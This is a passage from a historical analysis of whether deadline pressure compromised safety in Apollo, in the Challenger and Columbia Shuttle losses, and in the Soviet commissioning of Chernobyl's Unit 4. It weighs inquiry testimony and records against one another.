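Webb also had a budgetary reason to keep the deadline strict. Seamans remembers him telling congressional committees that even a small budget cut would rule out a landing within the decade. The argument worked for several years, and NASA's budget rose by 89 percent in the first year after the speech, 101 percent in the second and 38 percent in the third. But each time Webb used this argument, a late landing became harder to excuse.

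### What the date settled

An article in Aerospace America argues that the debate about how to reach the Moon could have dragged on without a deadline. The record of 1962 supports this fairly well. NASA's engineers had three main options. They could land a complete spacecraft with one giant rocket, assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit from several launches, or send a mother ship and a small lander to the Moon on one rocket. In the third plan, called lunar orbit rendezvous, the lander would have to find the mother ship again after taking off from the Moon.

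Wernher von Braun, whose centre in Alabama was building the rockets, had favoured assembly in Earth orbit. In June 1962 he surprised his staff by choosing the lander, because it offered "the highest confidence factor of successful accomplishment within this decade". Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that the lander plan left no spare weight if the crew turned out to need more protection from radiation. Webb overrode Wiesner in November and told Kennedy that NASA had to decide then if it was to keep its schedule.

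Early design freezes like this one are the best argument for a deadline. NASA also accepted a hazard in making it. A NASA study in June 1961 had listed lunar rendezvous as not fail-safe, because nobody could rescue a crew who missed the mother ship. The other plans had their own dangers, such as landing a much larger and heavier spacecraft, so the deadline probably did not make NASA choose the more dangerous plan. NASA still took time for further study. It called its choice tentative in July and reviewed the options again, as Wiesner's advisers had recommended, before making it final. The schedule mattered in November, when it gave Webb a reason to stop studying and decide.

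### All-up testing

George Mueller replaced Holmes in September 1963 and asked two engineers from outside Apollo, John Disher and Del Tischler, to assess the programme. They reported on 28 September that NASA was unlikely to land within the decade "with acceptable risk", and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. Invention & Technology's *Fire in the Cockpit!* gives their estimate of the odds of landing in time as about one in ten. Seamans found the briefing "unsatisfactory" and, according to some accounts, asked for the papers to be destroyed.

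Disher and Tischler's assessment is the best evidence that the date and safety were in conflict, because they wrote it before anything had gone wrong. They concluded that under the existing plan NASA could meet the date or keep Apollo safe, but not both. Mueller then changed the plan without moving the date.

Von Braun's team tested rockets in steps, flying a new first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding live upper stages one at a time. At the end of October Mueller ordered all-up testing, in which the first Saturn V Moon rocket would fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft. Von Braun thought the idea "sounded reckless", but he wrote back within days that he saw no fundamental reason against it. He asked only for formal fallback plans.

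Mueller had a good engineering argument. No crew would ever fly a rocket with a dummy second stage, and engineers would learn nothing about the real second stage from even a perfect flight of one. NASA also could not afford enough flights to prove the rocket reliable by repetition. The schedule of October 1962 included six uncrewed Saturn V launches. Six successes in a row would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a rocket that fails 39 percent of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 percent, NASA would have needed about 300 successes in a row. It could not fly that many, so it made sense to learn as much as possible from each flight.

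A first-stage failure would now also destroy the upper stages and the spacecraft, but nobody would be on board. The risk to crews came from a second change Mueller made at the same time, which cut the number of uncrewed flights from six to three. NASA eventually flew two.

If, for illustration, a fault in the upper stages appeared on one flight in four, two all-up flights would have a 44 percent chance of revealing it. Six step-by-step flights would have a 58 percent chance if only the last three had live upper stages, and six all-up flights would have an 82 percent chance. The safest plan would have combined Mueller's method with the old number of launches. Each Saturn V was extremely expensive, so NASA might have cut the number anyway, but the notes of Mueller's October meeting give the need to meet schedules as the reason for the new approach. Von Braun later agreed that without it NASA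 could not have landed as early as 1969.

### Late work at North American

North American Aviation was building the command module, which would carry the astronauts, and the second stage of the Saturn V. By the autumn of 1965 both were late. General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, took a team to the factory, and on 19 December he sent the company's president severely critical notes that became known as the Phillips report.

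According to *Moonport* (Benson and Faherty, 1978), the stated reason for the review of North American was the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed. Phillips's team found problems with welding and insulation on the rocket stage and corrosion in the spacecraft's oxidiser tanks. It had "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments on schedule or performance. When Phillips returned in April 1966, he thought North American was moving in the right direction.

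His report does not clearly support either side. He was pressing a company that already produced faulty work to produce it faster, which could easily have made the work worse. But his team went to the factory because of the missed dates, and it found the faults there. Benson and Faherty's list of problems from the report does not include the one that killed the crew, for which NASA was largely responsible.

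### The pure-oxygen cabin

In space, American astronauts breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, which allowed a thin, light cabin and a simple supply system. Mercury's designers first planned to fill the cabin with ordinary air while it was on the ground. Then, in April 1960, nitrogen from the cabin leaked into a test pilot's suit and he passed out. The engineers switched to pure oxygen on the ground, at slightly above atmospheric pressure, conditions in which materials burn far more fiercely than in air.

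They made that choice thirteen months before Kennedy's speech, so his deadline cannot have caused it. The deadline may have made NASA less willing to reconsider. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* describes how North American's engineers argued for a mixture of gases in Apollo, whose cabin had nearly six times the volume of Mercury's. NASA refused for reasons that were serious on any schedule. The mixture would have added weight and complexity, and astronauts breathing nitrogen could get the bends if the cabin lost pressure.

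NASA also had many warnings about fire. In 1964 Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, published an article calling the fire hazard of pure oxygen "especially great on the launching pad". In the autumn of 1966 Hilliard Paige, a vice president of General Electric, wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft. Paige told him not to rely on the safe record of earlier flights and warned that the first fire in a spacecraft "may well be fatal".

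Shea passed the letter to a deputy, who took seven weeks to answer because of "our usual press of more significant problems". The deputy reported that the hazard was low. Shea sent Paige the study, but added by hand that if a fire started, "we do have problems". A cabin fire was by then an accepted hazard, because Shea knew of the danger and went ahead.

The deputy's excuse shows how busy the office was, and a later target date would have left more time for Paige's letter. But the more significant problems were partly safety problems too, so Shea's staff were neglecting one danger while they worked on others. Part of the cooling and air system had burst into flames in a test, and there were signs that the propellant tanks might explode.

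### The fire of January 1967

The spacecraft for the first crewed flight reached Florida in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished. In the 1967 hearings recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident*, Floyd Thompson, who led the inquiry into the fire, testified that the manager had judged it "time to ship in order to keep things moving properly". Another witness said that workers had finished every item relevant to pure oxygen before the first crewed tests that autumn. The number of unfinished orders, like the number of waivers, makes the hazard look greater than it was.

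The flammable material is a clearer case. The cabin was full of Velcro, which astronauts used to hold loose equipment in place. That same August, Shea ordered a walk-through of the spacecraft to remove the material. Nobody carried out the order, and technicians later added more Velcro and some nylon nets. Shea said years later that he had meant the work to be finished by launch, which NASA had planned for 21 February. The inspection was due on 29 January.

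On 27 January Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into the spacecraft for a practice countdown on its own power. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA did not class the test as hazardous and had no emergency team at the pad. At 6:31 in the evening, a spark, probably from a damaged wire near Grissom's couch, started a fire that burned for about 25 seconds. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. The men died from breathing toxic gases. Robert Van Dolah, the inquiry's fire expert, testified that they could have escaped with minor injuries at most if the hatch had opened in two or three seconds and there had been a way to release the cabin pressure. North American was already designing a faster hatch for later spacecraft, but the astronauts had asked for it mainly to make spacewalks easier.

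NASA had also planned to run the test first without a crew. Invention & Technology reports that the agency dropped this step in the spirit of all-up testing. This is the best example of NASA dropping a check because of haste. It was also the opposite of Mueller's approach to rocket flights, which risked all the hardware but no people. An uncrewed test might have burned the cabin with nobody inside. It might also have ended without a fire, which would have increased everyone's trust in the spacecraft.

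The schedule clearly affected the order of the work, since people shipped the spacecraft before finishing it and tested it before clearing it out. But they were hurrying to meet a launch date in February, and the end of the decade was almost three years away. A two-month postponement would have left time for the 29 January inspection. The people in charge would probably still have kept the hatch and the oxygen, because they thought both were acceptable.

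### The inquiry and Congress

*Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979) quotes the review board's main conclusion that the Apollo team, in its devotion to the difficult problems of spaceflight, had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The six conditions that the board listed as leading to the disaster included the sealed oxygen cabin, the combustible material, the vulnerable wiring and the lack of an escape route, but did not include the deadline.

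This omission is only weak evidence that the deadline was not to blame. Most of the board's members worked for NASA, and Senator Len Jordan complained that some had run the parts of the programme under investigation. Unlike the R-16 commission, though, the board published nearly 3,000 pages and severely criticised NASA.

Compton (1989) writes in *Where No Man Has Gone Before* that critics asked whether the end-of-decade goal was "pushing Apollo out of control" and whether any race with the Soviet Union justified the haste. Webb and Mueller defended the goal and the schedule, and the congressional committees were mostly sympathetic. Members were angrier about the Phillips report, which Webb first said did not exist and then refused to hand over. Representative John Wydler partly blamed Congress, telling Webb that the committee had made things "too easy" for him.

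Frank Borman, an astronaut and member of the board, gave the most direct testimony about the schedule. He told the senators that he was extremely anxious to meet the programme's goals and wanted Americans to land first, but said he had never seen NASA knowingly sacrifice crew safety to an operational need. He said he would not accept "undue risk" and that astronauts who disliked a spacecraft "don't have to get in".

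Borman was probably telling the truth, but his claim covers only dangers that people recognised. He also said that he would have entered Grissom's spacecraft that day without hesitation, so he had missed the same hazard as everyone else. An astronaut's right to refuse protects him little if nobody has told him how fast the cabin will burn. Grissom knew the spacecraft was in poor shape, and had asked Shea to sit in on the test to see how messy the procedures were, but still got in.

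Smithsonian magazine blames the deadline for NASA managers' mistaken belief that the absence of fires so far was proof of safety. Mueller did tell Congress that the earlier programmes had made a cabin fire seem a remote possibility. But organisations also make this mistake without such a deadline. During two decades of Shuttle flights, NASA took comfort from the fact that falling foam had not yet caused a disaster.

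### The stand-down

After the fire, NASA stamped its launch schedules "UNDER REVIEW" for four months. Mueller later put the delay to the first crewed flight at 18 months. North American protected the wiring, replaced most of the flammable material and built a one-piece hatch that opened outward in seconds. The cabin now held 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the pad, and changed to pure oxygen during the climb. The new pad atmosphere kept the existing system for use in space, so NASA could probably have adopted it years earlier if someone in authority had asked for it.

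If Kennedy had promised a landing in 1967, the redesign after the fire would have made NASA miss the deadline. NASA would have had eleven months to repair the spacecraft and reach the Moon, and would have been under great pressure to do less work on the spacecraft. The margin Webb obtained by telephone in 1961 was about as long as the delay. Even with that margin, the schedule was tight. A month before the fire, Webb told von Braun that the programme was "so hemmed in" that it had little room for adjustments, and managers were saying publicly that a landing before the second half of 1969 would be difficult.

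Brooks and colleagues point out that the stand-down also gave the builders of the lunar lander, the Saturn V, the computers and the simulators time to catch up. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, thought that NASA might never have reached the Moon without the fire, because the investigation had uncovered "a whole barrel of snakes". The deadline had pushed people to choose a design and had helped to secure funding for it, but Slayton's remark suggests that before 1967 it had not made their work disciplined enough to find the faults.

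### Apollo 8

By the summer of 1968 the lander was the main obstacle. NASA had planned to test it in Earth orbit on the third Saturn V, the first to carry a crew, but the lander was not ready. In August George Low, who had replaced Shea, suggested flying without it and sending the crew to orbit the Moon in December.

The rocket's record was poor. Its first flight, in November 1967, had gone almost perfectly. On the second, in April 1968, it shook violently along its length, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart, which it would have to do to send a crew to the Moon. Engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground, but the repaired rocket first flew with Borman's crew aboard.

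Low argued that the third Saturn V would carry a crew whatever its destination. The May 1967 plan had already allowed for only two uncrewed flights, so the launch would be about as dangerous whether the crew went to Earth orbit or to the Moon. Going to the Moon would test navigation, communications and temperature control over the full distance, months before anyone tried to land. NASA made the final decision depend on Apollo 7, which flew the redesigned command module in Earth orbit for eleven days in October and fired its main engine eight times.

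The extra danger came from relying on that engine without a lander as a backup. On the way out, the spacecraft could follow a path that would swing it around the Moon and home again if the engine did not work. Once in lunar orbit, the crew could return only by firing the engine.

The deadline made sending Apollo 8 to the Moon attractive but probably not necessary. Day argues that the lander determined the programme's pace, because one fit to land on the Moon was not ready until the summer of 1969. If NASA had kept the Apollo 8 crew in Earth orbit, it could have rehearsed in lunar orbit in the spring, as it did with Apollo 10, and might still have landed that year with less time to spare. American intelligence reports that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon explain the choice of December at least as well as the deadline does. The change also did not replace a rehearsal,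 since NASA flew three crewed Saturn Vs before the landing, one more than it had planned in May 1967.

Borman commanded Apollo 8, which left on 21 December, circled the Moon ten times and came home safely. Even if the crew had faced a one-in-ten chance of dying, they would probably have returned safely, so their return is weak evidence that the risk was reasonable. Apollo 13 better illustrates the risk they had accepted. In April 1970 one of its oxygen tanks exploded on the way to the Moon, and the astronauts survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8, which carried no lander, would almost certainly have killed all three men.

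## Accident inquiries: schedule pressure before Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, each with a crew of seven: Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. After each loss, investigators looked for schedule pressure in interviews with managers and engineers and in their papers. Many people suspected that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit in time for a presidential speech. The Rogers Commission found no evidence of that, but found that NASA had promised more flights than it could properly prepare. The schedule pressure before Columbia broke up came from a launch date that was then still a year away.

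### The State of the Union rumour

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 on the morning of 28 January with Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, aboard. President Ronald Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, according to PBS's *President Reagan's televised speech to a nation after Challenger disaster*. Little writes in an article for the History Channel that Reagan planned to mention McAuliffe. NASA had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds, and another day's delay would have meant that McAuliffe was not in orbit for the speech.

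The suspicion soon reached Congress. By 28 February Representative Edward Markey had written to NASA about a White House connection. *Memo from Richard A. Hauser to Fred F. Fielding* (1986), sent from one White House lawyer to another, concerned his allegations. In the simplest version of the rumour, the White House told NASA to launch. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* (2024) calls for checking the White House logs from the 24 hours before lift-off. In another version, repeated in Lost Media Wiki's *1986 State of the Union Address*, William Graham hurried the launch to please Reagan. Graham was NASA's acting head and had worked for Reagan since the 1980 campaign, but a wiki is a weak source for his motives.

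NASA may have wanted the publicity for itself. The index in Congressional Record's *Space Sciences* lists an item from 20 March 1986 headed "NASA Sought State of the Union Plug". If the headline is accurate, NASA asked the White House for a mention in the speech, so its officials had a reason to care about the speech even without outside orders.

The Rogers Commission investigated a more specific claim, that the crew was to appear live during the address. Its staff interviewed everyone who would have worked on such a broadcast, and all denied that one was planned. NASA also scheduled no broadcasts in the first 48 hours of a flight, to let the crew adjust to weightlessness. Education Week (1985) supports this. It reported in December, before the accident, that McAuliffe would teach her two live lessons on the sixth day of the mission.

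The sworn denials are good evidence that nobody ordered the launch from outside, because an order would have passed through several people, all of whom would have had to lie. They are weaker evidence about what officials wanted, because a manager who knew about the speech could hope to launch before it and still truthfully swear that no outsider had pressed him. Sworn witnesses can also be wrong. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the Shuttle's boosters for NASA, testified that everyone had known about the trouble with the booster seals, but the Commission found that the most senior launch officials had not known how serious it was and that the readiness papers for the flight did not mention it.

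The way NASA decided to launch is a better argument against the rumour. The officials who argued with the engineers that night worked for the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and they did not tell the top launch officials about the argument. Graham and the White House are unlikely to have overruled a warning that never reached those top officials. A general wish to launch on the 28th might still have reached Marshall, but the Commission found no evidence of one.

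### The promised flight rate

NASA once planned to launch a Shuttle every week. Physics Today reports that the House Appropriations Committee and a panel of the National Research Council found even the later goal of 24 flights a year improbable. The nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system, and the Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 it had scheduled for 1986.

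NASA was running out of spare parts. It should have had 50,000 items in stock by the spring of 1986 but had received only 32,000, partly because managers had cut $83.3 million from a parts budget of $285.3 million. Technicians preparing Challenger took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters, including a fuel cell and common bolts. Paul Weitz of the astronaut office testified that taking parts from one orbiter for another exposed both to damage, since someone might leave a tool behind or step on a bundle of wires. All the orbiters would have been in use that spring, leaving none to borrow from. The borrowed parts are evidence of strain, but they did not cause the accident.

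Politicians and customers made the schedule harder to keep. When one customer postponed a satellite, NASA had to change the payloads of four flights. Late in planning, it also added a senator to one crew and a congressman to another. The congressman displaced Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from the Hughes company, who moved to Challenger three months before its last flight. One planner at Johnson Space Center complained that he spent more than half his time on late additions such as "chicken eggs". Another said his office's objections carried little weight against the political advantages of the changes.

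The flight rate was most closely connected to the cause of the accident through the readiness review. Senior managers reviewed Challenger on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a joint seal in that mission's recovered boosters, but they finished their inspection four days after Challenger's review. The finding reached Marshall the day before the launch, too late for the formal process.

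With more time between flights, senior managers could have discussed the damaged seal before they approved the next launch. But NASA had seen eroded seals on earlier flights and kept flying, so the managers would probably have approved it anyway. The Commission concluded only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

### The night before the launch

Each booster was a stack of segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and 37 feet around, sealed each joint. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, explained in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (1988) that when the booster ignited, its walls bowed outward and the joint opened slightly, so the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, engineers first found signs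 of gas leaking past a seal after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981.

In December 1982 NASA classed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. In July 1985, after a main seal failed in one joint, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, before anyone had corrected the fault. The officials who ran the top-level readiness review did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

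On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch the next morning. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time. They raised this with Marshall in a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall official, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and advised telling the Shuttle's programme manager. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into and decided not to.

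The Rogers Commission records that in a second conference that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. The best evidence came from the 53°F flight a year earlier, when soot had blackened the grease around almost a third of one joint. Somebody objected that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that there had been much less soot on that launch, but he could not quantify the danger.

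Mulloy rejected the recommendation. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then muted the line for half an hour. Boisjoly showed his photographs again while another engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers, and both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch.

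Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That night his team had instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, but could not. Kamanin had reasoned in much the same way before Soyuz 1. Few engineers could have proved that the Shuttle's booster would fail, because the seals had leaked before without destroying a Shuttle.

The flight rate may have affected the argument through a remark by Mulloy. A Commission interviewer quoted him as complaining that NASA would not be able to launch until April, which at 15 flights a year would have meant losing two or three launches. He seems to have been objecting to a temperature limit that would threaten every winter launch, and with it the promised rate. This launch needed only a warmer day, and Florida is often warmer than 53°F in winter. The forecast for 26 January had been in the mid-sixties.

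### Whether managers knowingly gambled

One view is that managers at NASA and Thiokol knew the launch was dangerous but went ahead because they cared more about the schedule. Mason's remark about hats supports this view. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in The Challenger Launch Decision (1996), arguing that the managers broke no rules and sincerely thought the seals were safe enough. After each flight with damaged seals, engineers and managers had analysed the damage and accepted it, and each acceptance had made the next one easier. Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case. In her account, schedule pressure still mattered, but it had become part of how people judged risk and did not have to override their judgment.

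Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. Mulloy defended the launch with reasons NASA had written down in 1982. Mason cited tests in which a ring still sealed after engineers had cut an eighth of an inch out of it. Even Boisjoly, the fiercest objector, said he had been comfortable flying with the damaged seals at the temperatures NASA had already experienced.

Habit explains Challenger's last launch less convincingly than the earlier launches, because nobody had flown with seals that cold. Thiokol's engineers had told their managers this in writing a few hours before launch. Anyone who goes ahead after such a warning has accepted a hazard, even if they don't think of it as a gamble.

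Feynman compared NASA's attitude to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one pull of the trigger decides that another must be safe. He also asked three engineers at Marshall and their manager, Lovingood, to write down the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200, while Lovingood eventually said 1 in 100,000. At 24 flights a year, the engineers' figure implies a failure about every eight years and Lovingood's about every 4,000. A manager who really believed the second figure was not knowingly gambling. But Feynman questioned only four people, after the accident and with the engineers listening to their manager's answer.

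Feynman thought that NASA's leaders had exaggerated how often the Shuttle could fly to win money from Congress, and then preferred not to hear from engineers that it couldn't fly that often. His theory falls between a knowing gamble and an honest mistake, and he admitted that many people had told him it was wrong. If he was right, the promised flight rate had weakened safety well before January 1986, by making leaders reluctant to hear bad news.

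Vaughan's account implies that replacing the managers would not be enough, because their successors would learn to accept damage in the same way. Columbia tested this because it involved different managers and a different part.

### How a planning date became fixed

NASA employees, several of them unprompted, told Columbia's investigators that they were worried about the deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, which would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the date to 2001, when a task force recommended saving money by limiting the Shuttle to four station flights a year. Planners rearranged station assembly to fit, and the Node 2 flight happened to fall on that day. By all accounts the date was realistic at the time, and managers assumed they could postpone it if they had good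 reason.

The Node 2 launch date became harder to move once NASA had staked its credibility on the plan, which Sean O'Keefe had proposed at the White House budget office before he became NASA's head. At his monthly briefings, more than half the slides usually dealt with the days of schedule margin left before Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Employees thought it was funny because they did not believe NASA could meet the date, but they also understood what headquarters wanted.

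The margin shrank quickly in 2002. Crews had to deliver the station's parts in a fixed order, so one late flight now delayed the flights behind it. In the summer, engineers found cracks that grounded the whole fleet, and Discovery was out of service for long-term maintenance. NASA was left with ten flights to launch in less than 16 months, or about seven and a half a year, under a plan that had assumed four station flights a year. In September managers changed the dates of four earlier launches but kept the Node 2 launch on 19 February.

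To recover time, the managers planned work over the winter holidays and a third shift at Kennedy Space Center. They also cut testing of Node 2, ran more tasks in parallel and reduced the requirements for inspecting the orbiters' structure. Adding workers need not make a flight more dangerous if they are well trained, but cutting tests and inspections removes chances to find faults. In December 2002 the managers told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, yet the official target stayed the same. The Board concluded that they were slowly accepting more risk for a schedule they probably could not meet. It described small pieces of risk adding up unnoticed, which is close to Rasmussen's drift towards the safety edge.

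### Managers and workers

Managers denied that there was schedule pressure and workers reported it, and the Board decided that the evidence supported the workers. Their testimony has weaknesses, since they spoke after seven people had died and those who volunteered were presumably among the most worried. One worker said only that the schedule "probably" affected decisions subconsciously, which nobody could check. But the briefing slides, the screensaver and the September email all date from before the accident, and they support the workers on the main point. Cowing adds that O'Keefe told the Shuttle programme to give weather forecasts as the chance that conditions would allow a launch, instead of the usual chance that they would prevent one. This would have conveyed the same information but drawn attention away from the danger.

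The managers may not have heard how strained the staff were. NASA praised people who found spare days in the schedule, and nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible. A manager who heard only about recovered days could easily have thought the staff were coping.

### The foam strikes

On 7 October 2002, a piece of insulating foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off a fitting on the fuel tank during a launch of Atlantis and dented the casing around one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had classed every other known loss of foam from that fitting this way. This time the programme's managers only assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause. Their report was due on 5 December, almost a month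 after the next planned launch, and the managers later postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

NASA's managers had a schedule reason not to delay the next flight. Holding it until after early December would have kept the crew waiting on the station past the agreed limit of 180 days in space and made Node 2 late. The crew limit was a medical concern unrelated to politics. But NASA was already planning stays of 205 days or more for later crews to keep to the assembly schedule, so its managers seem to have treated the limit as flexible when that helped them meet the date.

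At a readiness review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that the tank was safe because the fitting's design had not changed, although it had. The safety office put the chance that foam would stay on the fitting at 99 percent. The Board later found that foam had come off in seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. The managers approved the next flight, and Columbia launched after it on 16 January 2003.

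Foam from the same fitting hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, was also responsible for preparing the next flight. In October she had heard the argument for flying with the foam problem and had not objected. After the strike she looked it up and emailed the programme manager that it "was lousy then and still is". The Board found that most of her questions about the strike concerned the next launch rather than Columbia's safety. That focus is the clearest sign of the schedule's influence during the mission. But the next flight would have needed a better argument on any schedule, and a manager who thought Columbia was in danger would presumably have dealt with that first.

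### Where the causal link is weaker

The Board was more confident about the pressure than about its effects. It wrote that pressure from headquarters "unquestionably affected Columbia", but its formal finding was only that the countdown to Node 2 "may have begun to influence" decisions about the foam. Columbia was flying a science mission, not going to the station, and NASA had repeatedly postponed it in favour of more urgent flights. The flight mattered to the deadline mainly because technicians were due to convert the orbiter for station work after it landed.

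Foam had been hitting orbiters since the first Shuttle flight in 1981, after which engineers had to replace about 300 tiles. NASA treated most of the later strikes as a maintenance problem, long before anyone had chosen a date for Node 2. In 1992 it launched a Shuttle before closing an anomaly over lost foam. Calling the October foam loss an anomaly might not have stopped the next flight, because managers had closed earlier anomalies without fixing the problem. In 1983 they closed one after engineers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, though the readiness papers did not cover why the foam had come off.

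Investigators later cut open the same fittings on unused tanks and found hidden defects. Engineers could have done this at any time. The Node 2 date probably made them less likely to do it in the autumn of 2002, but it can't explain why they hadn't done it in earlier years.

The response to a debris strike in December 1988 suggests how much attitudes had changed by Columbia's last flight in 2003. Debris hit Atlantis during launch on the second flight after Challenger, and on the second day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, but NASA could have asked the military for pictures. The Board counted three requests for images by engineers or managers, none of which produced a picture.

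Haste also explains little of what happened on the first weekend after Columbia's launch. Engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend and estimated the size and speed of the foam quite accurately. They then predicted the damage with a model that engineers had tested on debris no larger than 3 cubic inches, although the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times that size. The programme's managers were short of time for almost everything else that winter, but they had seen no need for anyone to work over the holiday weekend, and a log entry for the evening of 17 January includes the words "no rush on this issue".

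## Economic records: Soviet plan deadlines and plants commissioned early

Soviet factories had deadlines at the end of every month, quarter and year, when managers reported how much of the state plan they had fulfilled. Ministries promised to finish new plants by the same dates. The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, entered service in December 1983 before a safety test had been completed. It exploded 28 months later, while staff were attempting the test again. Several of the proposed causal links between the year-end deadline and the explosion are weak.

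### Why factories stormed

Storming, the end-of-period rush that the R-16 team's pace resembled, arose from the way managers earned bonuses. A manager received a bonus for fulfilling 100 percent of the plan but usually not for reaching 99 percent, so the last few machines of the month could be worth more to him than all the others. Going far beyond 100 percent was unwise because planners used this year's output to set next year's target. A director who made 115 machines against a plan of 100 might face a plan of 112 the following year, so it was safer to hide some of the factory's capacity and finish at 101 or 102 percent.

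Late supplies made the rush worse. Many parts arrived in the last third of the month because suppliers were also rushing to meet their deadlines. Workers waited for the parts, then worked overtime and spent the first days of the next month recovering.

Suppose a factory must make 90 machines in a 30-day month and its inspectors can properly examine four a day. If the factory makes three a day, the inspectors have time to spare. If it makes 15 machines in the first ten days, 25 in the next ten and 50 in the last ten, they can properly examine only 40 of the last 50. The other ten leave with a hasty inspection or none, although the inspectors had time to examine 120 machines over the whole month.

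The American economist Joseph Berliner described storming in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew partly on interviews with émigrés. They remembered overtime, neglected maintenance and poor goods. They had reasons to remember the worst, but Soviet newspapers complained about storming too. The CIA's *Management and Working Conditions at Plant 659, Sverdlovsk* (1953) also mentions it. The habit lasted, and Alexeev was still writing about it in *The 'storming' pattern of enterprise behavior in a centrally planned economy* (1991), the year the Soviet Union broke up.

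It is much harder to say how many people were injured because of storming. For decades the Soviet government published no statistics on industrial injuries, so outsiders could not compare injuries in the last ten days of the month with those in the first ten. There is fairly good evidence that storming damaged quality, but the claim that it caused extra injuries is a reasonable guess.

### How a plant was accepted

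A new power station counted towards the plan once a State Commission had signed an acceptance certificate. The certificate could list unfinished work and the dates by which the builders promised to complete it. According to the exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev, cited by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, officials usually declared a project ready on the understanding that somebody would solve the remaining problems as quickly as possible, which allowed them to report the plan as fulfilled.

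Such a list of unfinished work functions like a waiver, and it can be harmless if the missing items are a fence or a coat of paint. But the pressure to finish dropped as soon as the commission signed. An unfinished item could cost everybody the year's bonus before the signature, but it had little consequence for them afterwards, and the builders had another plant to start.

The commission was also not very independent. In July 1986 Andrei Gromyko, a member of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, asked who did the final inspection of a nuclear power station. Boris Shcherbina, who had led the government's inquiry into Chernobyl, replied that it was a State Commission approved by the Ministry of Energy, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU 3 July 1986*. The ministry that needed the new capacity therefore had a say in who inspected it,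 much as Nedelin had chaired the commission for a missile he wanted launched.

The start-up dates of Soviet reactors suggest that year-end deadlines influenced scheduling. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database, nine of the 17 large RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, first supplied the grid in December. If the dates were spread evenly over the year, only one or two would fall in that month. Winter demand for electricity could explain some of this, but a ministry concerned only with winter would have aimed for October.

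Missing a date was common, however. Shcherbina told the Politburo that construction schedules for nuclear stations had been "systematically disrupted", so a late reactor did not necessarily ruin anyone. The temptation to sign early was probably greatest when a reactor was nearly ready in December, since one that was a year behind would miss the plan even if someone signed.

### The signature on Unit 4

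The best source for Unit 4's acceptance is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, which combines a revised judgment by the agency's safety advisers with two Soviet reports. In one of these reports, a commission under the engineer N. A. Shteynberg states that Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test that should have been part of its preparation.

According to WISE, the reactor began producing electricity on 20 December, although about six months usually passed between the end of construction and operation. On 31 December the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a document declaring that all the tests had succeeded. WISE takes this from the judges' verdict at his trial in 1987. If the verdict was right, Bryukhanov certified that the test was done rather than just leaving it on a list of unfinished work.

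According to WISE, thousands of employees would have lost bonuses and other benefits if the deadline had been missed, with up to three months' pay at stake. This is the clearest statement of a deadline motive, but WISE is a secondary source and gets at least one figure wrong. It says the staff celebrated their first million kilowatt-hours in March 1984, which a reactor of this size produces in about an hour.

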